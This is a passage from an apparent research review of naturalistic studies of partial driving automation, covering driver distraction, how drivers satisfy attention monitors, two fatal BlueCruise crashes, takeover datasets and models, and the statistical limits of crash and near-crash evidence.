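Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on, which makes its effect on attention harder to isolate. The Virginia Tech borrowers had about twice the odds of using it on controlled-access interstates as on business or industrial roads, and about half the odds in rain as in clear weather. These easier conditions leave more room for secondary tasks, so some of the distraction that researchers associate with automation may come from the driving conditions instead.

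A team in Utah lent Level 2 cars to 30 people for six to eight weeks of commuting and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. The team could then compare automated driving with manual driving that people chose and manual driving they were told to do.

Drivers did more secondary tasks, fidgeted more and showed more signs of fatigue when using automation than when they chose to drive manually. But none of these differences was statistically significant when automated driving was compared with driving on days without automation. Drivers seem to choose manual driving at moments that need their full attention, so those periods make manual driving in general look more attentive than it is.

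Phone use also rose from week to week whether the automation was on or off. Some of the apparent adaptation to automation may be drivers getting comfortable in a borrowed car or forgetting the cameras.

The Utah result weakens the case that automation causes distraction, but it does not overturn the other studies. Thirty drivers may be too few to reveal a moderate difference, and the overall measure of secondary tasks included listening to the radio, which is much less of a concern than texting. The owners in the Virginia Tech study and the Volvo drivers did more visual and manual tasks in particular.

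### How drivers learn to satisfy the car's monitor

MIT's research on Tesla's Autopilot has produced both reassuring and worrying results. In 2019, Fridman and MIT colleagues reported that Tesla owners stayed vigilant enough to take over when Autopilot ran into difficulty. But the study relied on occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, so it would miss hazards that drivers never noticed.

MIT researchers later modelled where drivers look just before and after switching Autopilot off. The model covers 290 occasions when drivers did this, which some press reports wrongly described as 290 people. NTSB cites 2021 work by Morando and colleagues, from the same line of research, as evidence that the average and longest glances away from the road are longer in Level 2 driving than in manual driving. This does not strictly contradict the 2019 finding, since a driver can look away for longer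 and still look back in time, as long as nothing happens suddenly.

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab studied how drivers respond to a car's attention checks. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and they covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, the car displayed a reminder, then a series of stronger alerts. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

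The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently had not moved the wheel enough, much as with the unnecessary alerts in the Virginia Tech cars. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

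Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while escalations fell by 64 percent. Despite the drop in escalations, the video suggested that drivers had become less attentive. During the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers looked away more, did more secondary tasks and more often had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert ended.

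Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how to make the alert stop. The reminders were very effective at getting them to move the steering wheel, which the car could measure, but much less effective at getting them to watch the road. The trial did not compare these drivers with their own manual driving, so it shows how people adapt to a monitor, not how much distraction Autopilot adds. It also does not show whether many short lapses are more or less dangerous than a few long ones.

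### Two fatal crashes with hands-free driving

A system that watches the driver's eyes with a camera should be harder to fool by nudging the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise has such a camera on the steering column and lets people drive hands-free on approved highways. Only one of the 30 Utah drivers had a hands-free system, so we can learn little about these cars from that study. The NTSB investigated two crashes from early 2024 in much more detail, but its investigation covered only two drivers. Both were driving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode and hit stopped vehicles without braking or steering.

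On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio struck a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars. Ford also did not expect automatic emergency braking to respond reliably in such conditions, so the main protection was the driver's attention.

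In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, while the car covered about 167 metres. The monitoring software still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

This happened because the software alerted the driver only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward look of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look at the screen for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never get an alert. The driver had received alerts for longer looks away, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

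Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test for top ratings, which requires a warning when short glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit unless he looked at the road for two seconds between glances, which is possible given the surviving data.

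The crash also shows a weakness in a common research measure. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend that single glances away from the road last no more than two seconds, and many researchers count glances longer than that. This driver's last three looks at the screen were all shorter, so a study that counted only long glances would have recorded none in the last five seconds before the crash, although his eyes were off the road for 80 percent of that time.

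In the Philadelphia crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. The monitoring software classed the Ford driver as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image from the system's camera showed her holding a rectangular object at about the top of the steering wheel.

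Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and asked a driver to look at a phone held there. The software consistently classified this as looking at the road, because the phone was in the same direction. Human coders who judge only by gaze direction could make the same mistake, though they can often see the driver's hands too.

NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. This is plausible, but two crashes cannot show how much the automation contributed. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably using her phone. People in that state also crash without automation. There is no recording of how the San Antonio driver behaved without BlueCruise. To measure the automation's contribution, researchers would need to compare such crashes with ordinary hands-free driving, as naturalistic studies do with baselines.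 NTSB's summary of naturalistic and on-road research cites only studies that found more distraction with Level 2 systems and omits the weaker and contrary results from Virginia Tech's loaned cars.

The crashes fit what the Tesla drivers did with their steering wheels. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), MIT researcher Pnina Gershon describes "check behaviors", glances or touches just long enough to prevent an alert without restoring the driver's attention. The San Antonio data cannot show whether the driver did this on purpose, but his brief looks at the road had the same effect on the monitor.

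Gershon also points out that a car's central display now combines maps, music, messages and vehicle information, so it is hard to tell whether a glance at it is related to driving. The San Antonio driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. Many researchers would count navigation as part of driving, so a coder might reasonably have labelled his last looks at the screen as driving-related.

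## What happens when control passes between driver and car?

Drivers who use driving automation take control back often, usually without a request from the car. In the portion of BATON that Wang and colleagues use for testing, drivers did so 1,793 times in about 89 hours with at least one assistance function on, or once every three minutes. Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system for mapped highways, seems to stay on longer. In a fleet of 5,829 equipped cars, drivers switched the system on 422,000 times in ten months and covered 2.8 million miles with it (NHTSA, 2024), an average of 6.6 miles per use, or about six minutes at highway speed.

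### Why everyday takeovers differ from simulated ones

Much of the research on takeovers comes from driving simulators, where researchers time how long drivers take to respond to an alert from the automation. They also need a rule for when a response counts as a takeover. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* reports that Zeeb set the threshold at 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent on the brake pedal. Takeover times vary widely even when timed from the alert. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou cite Eriksson and Stanton (2017), who recorded non-urgent takeovers lasting from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

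This design suits emergencies. According to *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, a simulator study of overtaking, people using automation would regularly take over by choice when nothing is urgent, but researchers had paid little attention to these takeovers. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) add in *Takeover Context Matters* that experimenters repeat a single scenario to get comparable data, so they cannot capture the variety of reasons people take over.

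On the road, there is usually no alert from which to time the driver's response. In 92.5 percent of BATON's takeovers, the driver braked, accelerated or steered within the three seconds before the automation switched off. Wang and colleagues class the rest as system-initiated, but in some of these the driver may have pressed a cancel button, which would not register as braking, accelerating or steering.

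When the car gives no alert, researchers can't measure a reaction time, so they usually treat the logged disengagement as time zero and examine the seconds before and after it. The driver has often started to brake or steer before that point, which may be what made the system disengage.

### Why drivers take back control

In 2021, MIT researchers led by Pnina Gershon published a study of thousands of transfers of control in cars with Super Cruise. Gershon was surprised that drivers kept taking control and giving it back (Dalgaard, 2021, *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*). The team sorted the transfers by level of decision. Strategic transfers concern the route, such as leaving the highway, manoeuvre transfers include lane changes, and control transfers are moment-to-moment corrections to speed or position. A driver who takes over to reach an exit is not necessarily dissatisfied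 with the automation, so a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure of how well a system drives.

Yang and colleagues tried to identify types of takeover from the car's movements alone. They used recordings from MIT's long-running study of eight people driving with Super Cruise and eight with Tesla's Autopilot. They included only takeovers that followed at least 10 seconds of assisted driving and led to at least 10 seconds of manual driving. A program then grouped takeovers with similar speed, braking and steering in the first 10 seconds of manual driving.

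| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Mean speed | Autopilot | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with little braking or steering | 143 | 63 mph | 324 | 63 mph |
| Braking | 52 | 58 mph | 119 | 52 mph |
| Accelerating | 12 | 24 mph | 42 | 26 mph |
| Evasive, with braking and steering | 7 | 12 mph | 25 | 18 mph |
| Right swerve | None | | 14 | 14 mph |

Most takeovers were uneventful. Even those made by braking were often planned, with drivers apparently slowing for an exit ramp. When a highway exit followed within a minute, it came about 15 seconds after a braking takeover, compared with 30 seconds after a normal one for Super Cruise and 22 for Autopilot.

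The low-speed types of takeover look more like signs of dissatisfaction. They happened close behind another vehicle, at speeds far below the limit. Before the accelerating takeovers, Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 mph in ten seconds, and the driver then sped up again. Yang and colleagues suggest that these drivers were correcting unwanted behavior by the car.

These small groups are less certain. The seven evasive takeovers with Super Cruise came from three drivers, and all 16 people in the study were men. Yang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at a diagram of how similar the takeovers were, so another team might have grouped them differently. The "right swerves" could include ordinary right turns, since a driver turning at a junction would also slow down and turn the wheel a long way. Super Cruise works only on mapped highways, which could explain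 why its drivers had no right swerves.

A smaller MIT analysis, *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), covers two Tesla drivers over 98 trips and about 97 hours. Its statistical model linked even small steering movements and speed changes to Autopilot switching off. Road type and the driver's experience were also linked to using the system, while speed and surrounding vehicles mattered little in steady driving. Turning the wheel is one way to switch Autopilot off, so the steering result may partly reflect how drivers took over instead of what led them to do so. Two drivers are also too few to separate general patterns from personal habits.

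### When Super Cruise disengages first

Sometimes the system starts the transfer. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 people who each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system issued 265 immediate requests to take over, about one every 21 miles. The triggers included system failures, construction zones, and drivers accelerating beyond what the speed control could manage. Individual drivers received between 0 and 52 requests.

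Gershon and colleagues analysed the 187 cases in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least 10 seconds. Coders labelled where the driver was looking in every frame from 10 seconds before the disengagement to 10 seconds after.

Drivers responded to the disengagement by looking down at the instrument cluster more often. In the five seconds before it, 83 percent of their glances were at the road and 8 percent at the cluster. In the five seconds after it, 68 percent were at the road and 27 percent at the cluster. Long glances at the road also became shorter. Before the disengagement, 15 percent of road glances lasted longer than an estimated 6.6 seconds or so, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.1 to 11.2 seconds). Afterwards, 15 percent lasted longer than 1.8 seconds.

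The most plausible explanation is that drivers wanted to know what the car was doing. Super Cruise shows its status on a light bar on the steering wheel, and the coders counted glances at the wheel as glances at the instrument cluster. Looks at the centre screen or down at the lap, where a phone might be, fell from 5 percent to 2 percent. The disengagement therefore seems to have interrupted distraction but also drawn attention away from the road.

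Drivers' hands returned to the wheel faster than their eyes returned to the road. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time before the disengagement and 21 percent shortly after it. In the journal version of the study, *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon and colleagues estimate that the share of drivers with a hand on the wheel levelled off after 1.5 seconds, while glances at the road took 6.1 seconds to start recovering. A car at 70 mph travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds.

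Drivers who had been hands-free took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering, against 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise keeps centring the car until the driver actively steers, and in 89 percent of cases adaptive cruise control continued to control the speed afterwards. These times may therefore not apply to a system that switches everything off at once.

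### What happened to the gap in ADAS-TO

Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset has a much larger set of everyday takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 vehicle models. Each clip includes road video and the car's signals from 10 seconds before the logged disengagement to 10 seconds after. A comma device recorded each clip, either while running openpilot or while only logging the car's factory system. About two-thirds of the clips are of factory systems.

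Wang and Zhou wanted to study how drivers respond to the traffic ahead, so they first removed takeovers that had another obvious purpose. They used simple rules to flag likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers then checked the video.

| What the driver was doing | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25.5% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 18.8% |
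| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 15.7% |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 1.5% |

About 60 percent of the takeovers came with a turn, a stop or a lane change. The final analysis excludes these and uses 6,206 of the lane-keeping and following clips. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they agreed on 79 percent (kappa 0.53). Some planned manoeuvres therefore probably remain in the sample, and some responses to traffic are probably missing.

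Drivers braked or steered in most of these takeovers, and in 65.6 percent of those cases they began while the automation was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Much of this order comes from how the systems work, since pressing the brake commonly switches off the speed control. It therefore doesn't show that drivers react faster than the automation. But because a driver's response can start before the logged disengagement, a study that timed responses only from the disengagement would miss the first part.

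Safety margins often kept shrinking after the driver had control. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou compared the lowest time to collision in the five seconds before disengagement with the lowest in the five seconds after, and the later value was lower in 78.5 percent of these takeovers. The share was 78.4 percent in the 994 cases where the car followed the same vehicle for the full five seconds, so a change of lead vehicle doesn't explain the result. Across all 3,827 takeovers with valid readings before and after, whether or not the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, the later value was lower in 62.5 percent.

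When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, meaning that the time to collision had returned to its earlier level or the gap had stopped shrinking. That estimate is less certain, because in 772 of the 2,031 cases the recorder lost track of the vehicle ahead before either happened. Some of those vehicles may have left the lane, which would have ended the conflict, while others may still have been there.

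### Why a shrinking margin does not prove that the takeover caused it

Many drivers take over because the gap is already closing, and it keeps closing until their braking takes effect. If neither vehicle changes speed, time to collision falls by one second every second. A shorter time to collision just after a takeover therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the driver made things worse.

In general, while a car is closing on the vehicle ahead, its time to collision changes at a rate of

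$$-1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2},$$

where $s$ is the gap, $c$ is the closing speed and $b$ is how much harder the following car is braking than the one ahead. Time to collision starts to rise only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$.

Suppose a driver switches off the automation 40 metres behind another car while closing at a steady 5 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 8 seconds. Half a second later, with the gap at 37.5 metres and the time to collision at 7.5 seconds, the driver starts braking at 2 metres per second squared. Any braking harder than 25 / 37.5, or about 0.7 metres per second squared, makes the time to collision rise, so it starts rising immediately. The two cars reach the same speed 2.5 seconds later, about 31 metres apart. This driver handled the situation well, but the takeover would still count towards the 78.5 percent.

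Wang and Zhou's choice of cases probably explains much of the rise from 62.5 to 78.5 percent. They selected takeovers in which the car was still closing at time zero, and in most of these the time to collision would fall further.

A takeover could still reduce the safety margin in some cases. If a driver presses the cancel button while adaptive cruise control is braking, the braking may ease before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. Researchers can't tell how often this happens because, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge, the recordings don't show what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on. In some cases the system would have braked in time, and in others the driver may have prevented a crash.

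The most dangerous cases raise the same problem. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeovers with low margins, strong responses or unusual movements. The most common traffic situation was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, which occurred in 323 cases. In another 82, a vehicle suddenly cut in front. In 40 percent of the rapid-closing cases, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover, but it had already been falling beforehand.

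### Looming and the Gazis-Herman-Rothery law

As a car gets closer, its image in the driver's eye grows. Looming is how fast that image grows relative to its size, and for a vehicle straight ahead it is approximately the closing speed divided by the gap:

$$\Lambda = \frac{c}{s}.$$

At a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, looming is 5 / 40 = 0.125 per second, so the image grows by about 12.5 percent a second. Looming is the inverse of time to collision, which is 8 seconds here. It has an advantage for modelling because it falls smoothly to zero when the gap stops closing, while time to collision becomes infinite.

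Wang and Zhou used looming to describe how hard drivers brake after taking over. They started from a car-following law, a formula for how a driver adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead, which Gazis, Herman and Rothery published in 1961:

$$a = -\gamma\, v^m\, \frac{c_\tau}{s_\tau^{\,l}}.$$

Here $a$ is the driver's acceleration and $v$ is the driver's speed. The closing speed $c_\tau$ and the gap $s_\tau$ are the values from $\tau$ seconds earlier, because the driver takes that long to respond. The minus sign means that the driver brakes when the gap is closing. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the response, $m$ sets how much it depends on speed, and $l$ sets how much it depends on the gap.

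Wang and Zhou fitted these numbers to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They obtained $\gamma = 3.21$, $m = 0.74$, $l = 1.22$ and $\tau = 0.34$ seconds. While the gap is closing, and leaving out the delay to keep the formula short, the law becomes

$$a = -3.21\; v^{0.74}\, s^{-0.22}\, \Lambda.$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a van travelling at 20. Looming is 5 / 30, or 0.167 per second. Since $25^{0.74}$ is about 10.8 and $30^{-0.22}$ is about 0.473, the acceleration is −3.21 × 10.8 × 0.473 × 0.167, or about −2.7 metres per second squared. If the van holds its speed, steady braking of about 0.4 metres per second squared would avoid a collision. Under the law, then, the driver brakes firmly at first and eases off as the closing speed drops. This matches the recordings, in which drivers' strongest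 braking was generally harder than strictly necessary.

If the closing speed doubles at the same gap, looming doubles and so does braking, to 5.5 metres per second squared. If the car's speed halves while the gap and looming stay the same, braking falls to about 1.6. If the gap and the closing speed both halve at a car speed of 25 metres per second, looming stays the same but braking rises slightly, to 3.2. The fitted delay includes delays in the car and in the signal processing as well as the driver's reaction time.

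To test the law, Wang and Zhou fitted it to data from some drivers and used it to simulate others. When the simulation was given the real movements of the vehicle ahead, its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres. The error rose to 1.84 metres when the simulation had to predict those movements too. The Intelligent Driver Model, a well-known alternative, did almost exactly as well, at 1.35 and 1.84 metres, and a third model, by Gipps, did slightly worse. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the Gazis-Herman-Rothery law to the Intelligent Driver Model. Wang and Zhou chose it because its terms are easy to interpret. Its good fit does not show that drivers judge the situation by looming alone.

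### Excess looming before a takeover

Wang and Zhou used a model of how people brake to test whether drivers take over when the automation brakes less than a person would. They started the simulated driver from the car's actual state one second earlier, with the same vehicle ahead, and compared the simulated outcome with the real one. Excess looming is the amount by which the real looming exceeds the simulated looming, or zero if it does not.

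Suppose an assisted car is 40 metres behind another, closing at 2 metres per second, and does not slow down. A second later the gap is 38 metres, and looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, is 2 / 38, or 0.053 per second. If the simulated driver had cut the closing speed to 1.5 metres per second, the gap would have been about 38.2 metres and looming 0.039. Excess looming is the difference, about 0.013 per second. That is near the top of the range in the data, where nine-tenths of the measured values were below 0.015.

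The main analysis covers 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car began closing on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in disengagement within three seconds. After adjusting for speed, closing speed and current looming, Wang and Zhou found that the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher for each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming (confidence interval 11 to 31 percent). Disengagements occurred in about 1.8 percent of the quarter-second intervals, so a 20 percent rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2 percent. The link also held in comparisons within the same drive and when they left out the five drivers with the most data.

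Adding excess looming improved prediction only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a score for ranking risky intervals above safe ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A flexible machine-learning model that used the car's recent movements did about as well without excess looming.

The simulated driver may also not represent ordinary driving. Wang and Zhou fitted the model to people who had just decided to intervene, and who may have braked harder than they would in everyday following. Excess looming was above zero in 79 percent of the intervals, so the assisted cars usually closed in faster than the model would have. Either the automation brakes later than people do, or the model is unusually cautious. The data aren't enough to tell which, although the result is consistent with drivers taking over when the car brakes later than they would like.

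### Detecting a takeover and anticipating one

A car that could predict when its driver was about to take over could prepare, for instance by making the transfer smoother. BATON, a dataset of 204.9 hours of driving by 173 people, includes video of the road and the cabin. Wang and colleagues use it to test how well programs can predict, from five seconds of a drive, whether control will pass between driver and car in the next three seconds.

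Such a test can accidentally become too easy through leakage, which occurs when a program's input contains the answer. In BATON, the signals that show whether assistance is on are also used to define a takeover, so Wang and colleagues withhold them, along with two other signals from the automation's controller. This matters most for predicting handovers, where one program's score fell from 0.360 to 0.222 without the four signals.

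A driver who brakes is already taking over, even if the system has not yet disengaged. A program that receives the brake signal can score well by recognising a takeover in progress rather than predicting one, so Wang and colleagues split the task in two.

In detection, the program is given six signals that record the driver's braking, accelerating and steering. In anticipation, it is given none of them, and every example that leads to a takeover must end at least one second before the driver's first action. To score well, the program would have to rely on the road, the car's movements or the driver's behaviour before the takeover.

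The scores below measure how well a program ranks real events above false ones. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of examples that lead to an event. The last column shows how many events the best program caught when limited to one false alarm per hour of driving.

| Task | Random guessing | Best main score | Caught at one false alarm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
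| Predicting a handover | 0.148 | 0.335 | 7% |
| Detecting a takeover | 0.120 | 0.514 | 28% |
| Anticipating a takeover | 0.035 | 0.070 | 2% |

The same program that scored 0.479 on detection scored 0.056 on anticipation, partly because takeovers make up a smaller share of the anticipation examples. Its score also fell relative to chance, from four times to 1.6 times. Wang and colleagues tried longer recordings of up to 60 seconds, the driver's posture, more complex networks and training from another program that had access to the driver's actions, but no version scored above 0.070.

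Wang and colleagues conclude that the signals contain little information about a coming takeover. This is plausible, since the same tools work much better when their input includes the driver's actions. People may take over because they have remembered an exit or noticed a car beside them, and BATON has no side or rear cameras. But the anticipation test covers only 92 takeovers, by drivers who were not in the training data, and a better program might still succeed. A score of twice chance may even be a faint sign that the signals contain some useful information. Wang and colleagues suggest recording gaze or bodily signals, though nobody can tell from BATON whether those would help.

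For now, a car with these sensors would have to be ready for a takeover that comes without warning. Even at detecting takeovers, the program is weaker than its overall score suggests. On a stricter measure that counts each takeover once, it did well when only the automated steering switched off, scoring 0.72. It scored 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together, which suddenly leaves the driver to do everything.

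General-purpose AI models did not do well either. Wang and colleagues gave twelve vision-language models three still frames per camera from each example, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.202 on detection. Newer models given more of the video might do better.

Video of the surroundings made handovers easier to predict, raising the score from 0.236 to 0.335, probably because people tend to switch the automation on in particular kinds of traffic and on particular kinds of road. Training on earlier trips by the same drivers nearly doubled the handover score without video, to 0.454, but raised the detection score only from 0.479 to 0.532. When people switch the system on seems to depend largely on individual preference, while the physical act of taking over looks similar across drivers.

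### Whose takeovers these are

Both large datasets come from volunteers who chose to buy and install aftermarket comma devices. Many probably know more about driving automation than the average car owner. They may take over sooner because they understand the system's limits, or later because they trust it. The device's driver monitoring could also affect how ready they are to take over.

BATON covers a particularly narrow range of systems, since 96 percent of its transitions come from a single combination of steering and speed control. Differences between systems can therefore hardly confuse the results. But a system that disengages after a lighter touch on the wheel, or resists the driver's steering, would produce a different pattern of signals before each takeover, which a program trained on BATON might not recognise.

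ADAS-TO covers more factory systems but has no cabin video. Wang and Zhou can see that a driver braked late, but not whether the driver was reading a message, watching the road with a foot over the pedal, or waiting to see whether the car would slow down by itself. They therefore can't connect the shrinking margins to the distraction that other naturalistic studies have measured. The clips also cover only the 20 seconds around each takeover, so they don't show how many hours people drove or how often they took over.

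MIT's recordings fill some of these gaps because they include cabin video of people using factory systems. But the Super Cruise study has 14 drivers, the comparison with Autopilot has 16, and the early Autopilot model has two. These samples may overlap, because all three draw on the same MIT study. ADAS-TO and BATON share no recordings, but Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou worked on both and collected the data in much the same way. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams recording different kinds of drivers.

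## What can these studies not show about safety, or about drivers in general?

Long glances away from the road and late takeovers matter because they might lead to crashes. To find out whether partial automation makes crashes more or less common, researchers would have to compare crashes per mile with the system on and with it off. Crashes are so rare that none of the studies described so far recorded enough of them for a useful comparison.

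### How many miles would be enough?

The 120 people in Virginia Tech's loaned cars drove 216,585 miles and had 66 near-crashes and five crashes, all minor. Three drivers struck a kerb or median, one had a low-speed mishap while parking, and one hit the gate of a bus-only toll lane. Only the driver who hit the gate had been using the automation, and Russell and colleagues note that this driver had already overridden it by braking.

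Suppose that people driving manually have $\lambda$ events per mile, and that automation cuts this rate by 20 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. The miles they need in each condition are then about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda+0.8\lambda)}{(0.2\lambda)^2} \approx \frac{353}{\lambda}.$$

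The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two probabilities. The rest of the numerator reflects random variation in the two counts. The denominator is the square of the difference in rates, so detecting a 10 percent fall would take about four times as many miles.

| Event | Approximate rate | Miles needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Death on US roads (2024) | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 29 billion |
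| Any crash in the loaned cars | 2.3 per 100,000 miles | 15 million |
| Crash or near-crash above 40 mph in the loaned cars | 19 per 100,000 miles | 1.9 million |
| Any near-crash in the loaned cars | 30 per 100,000 miles | 1.2 million |

Even for near-crashes, the two conditions together would need nearly 11 times the mileage of the whole study. The row for driving above 40 mph is more relevant because people mostly use automation at those speeds. The Super Cruise fleet drove 2.8 million miles with the system on in ten months, and at that rate it would need more than 8,000 years to cover the mileage required for deaths.

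Larger effects take fewer events to detect. If automation halved the event rate, the number needed would drop from 353 to about 47. At the event rate above 40 mph, collecting that many would still take roughly 250,000 miles in each condition, and the study had 70,340 miles with both functions on and 42,431 with neither. It could easily have missed a halving of the risk, so its finding of no statistical relationship between automation and safety-critical events is not evidence that driving is equally safe with and without automation.

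### Can near-crashes stand in for crashes?

Adding near-crashes to crashes gives researchers many more events to analyse, but it helps only if the two have similar causes. Much of the evidence that they do comes from the 100-Car study, where near-crashes were roughly 10 to 15 times as common as crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found that the conditions with the most near-crashes also had the most crashes. Near-crash counts accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in crash counts when events were grouped by weather, lighting or the driver's age, but only 50 percent when they were grouped by traffic density.

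Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because most driving takes place in clear weather, so most crashes and near-crashes do too, whatever causes them. Comparing individual drivers is more informative. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23 percent higher expected number of crashes, although this too partly reflects how much each person drove.

Guo and colleagues also compared odds ratios calculated from crashes alone with odds ratios from crashes and near-crashes together. The combined data always gave smaller ratios, with narrower confidence intervals. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose drivers are distracted in one in ten baselines, and the events are as follows:

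| | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 20 | 100 |
| Attentive | 40 | 600 |

The odds of distraction in the baselines are 1 to 9. From crashes alone, the odds ratio is (20/40) × 9 = 4.5. With near-crashes included, it is (120/640) × 9, or about 1.7. The second ratio is lower because one in six of the distracted drivers' crashes and near-crashes was a crash, compared with one in sixteen of the attentive drivers'. If the proportion of crashes had been the same in both groups, adding near-crashes would not have changed the ratio.

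Guo and colleagues recommend treating a pooled estimate as a lower limit on the true risk. This held for every factor they tested, but their data included fewer than 70 crashes and no partial automation.

Critics doubt that crashes and near-crashes are similar enough to pool. Knipling and af Wåhlberg point out in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that 54 percent of the 100-Car crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 8 percent of the near-crashes. A driver who drifts off an empty road often crashes without any close call that a recorder would flag.

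The mix of crash types also changes with severity. In SHRP 2, 54 percent of the 98 most severe crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with 12 percent of the 597 most minor ones. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that injury and fatal crashes make up 22 percent of US crashes but cause 91 percent of the total harm. Researchers could therefore learn little about the most harmful crashes from a dataset full of kerb strikes and hard braking, even if the data were accurate.

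Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* cites a naturalistic study of truck drivers in which safety-critical events were 1.9 times as likely when coders rated the driver as less tired. In another, event rates were lowest before dawn, when crashes caused by falling asleep are most common. The likely reason is that alert drivers brake and swerve more, and researchers count those manoeuvres as events, so these results probably don't show that tired truck drivers are safer.

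The two sides disagree most about drivers who do not react. In the 100-Car study, drivers reacted in 95 percent of near-crashes but only 66 percent of crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues argue that failing to react determines how an event ends but is not a risk factor that started it. Knipling replies that falling asleep or failing to see a hazard is a cause in its own right. In a large US investigation of truck crashes, absent or faulty reactions made up 65 percent of the known driver errors.

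Knipling's objection is especially strong for partial automation, where the main worry is a driver who does not react. Virginia Tech reported that in all 14 of the 100-Car crashes in which the participant hit a vehicle ahead, that vehicle had stopped, whereas most of the milder conflicts involved a moving one. Both drivers in the fatal BlueCruise crashes also hit stopped vehicles, without braking or steering. A driver who does not react either crashes or, if the road happens to be clear, produces no event that the triggers would detect.

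Automation can also inflate the number of near-crashes. In nine of the 12 near-crashes that happened in the loaned cars with both functions on, the driver braked hard behind another vehicle. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that the system might have resolved these situations without help. If so, wary drivers who step in early would add more near-crashes to the count than drivers who trust the system and wait.

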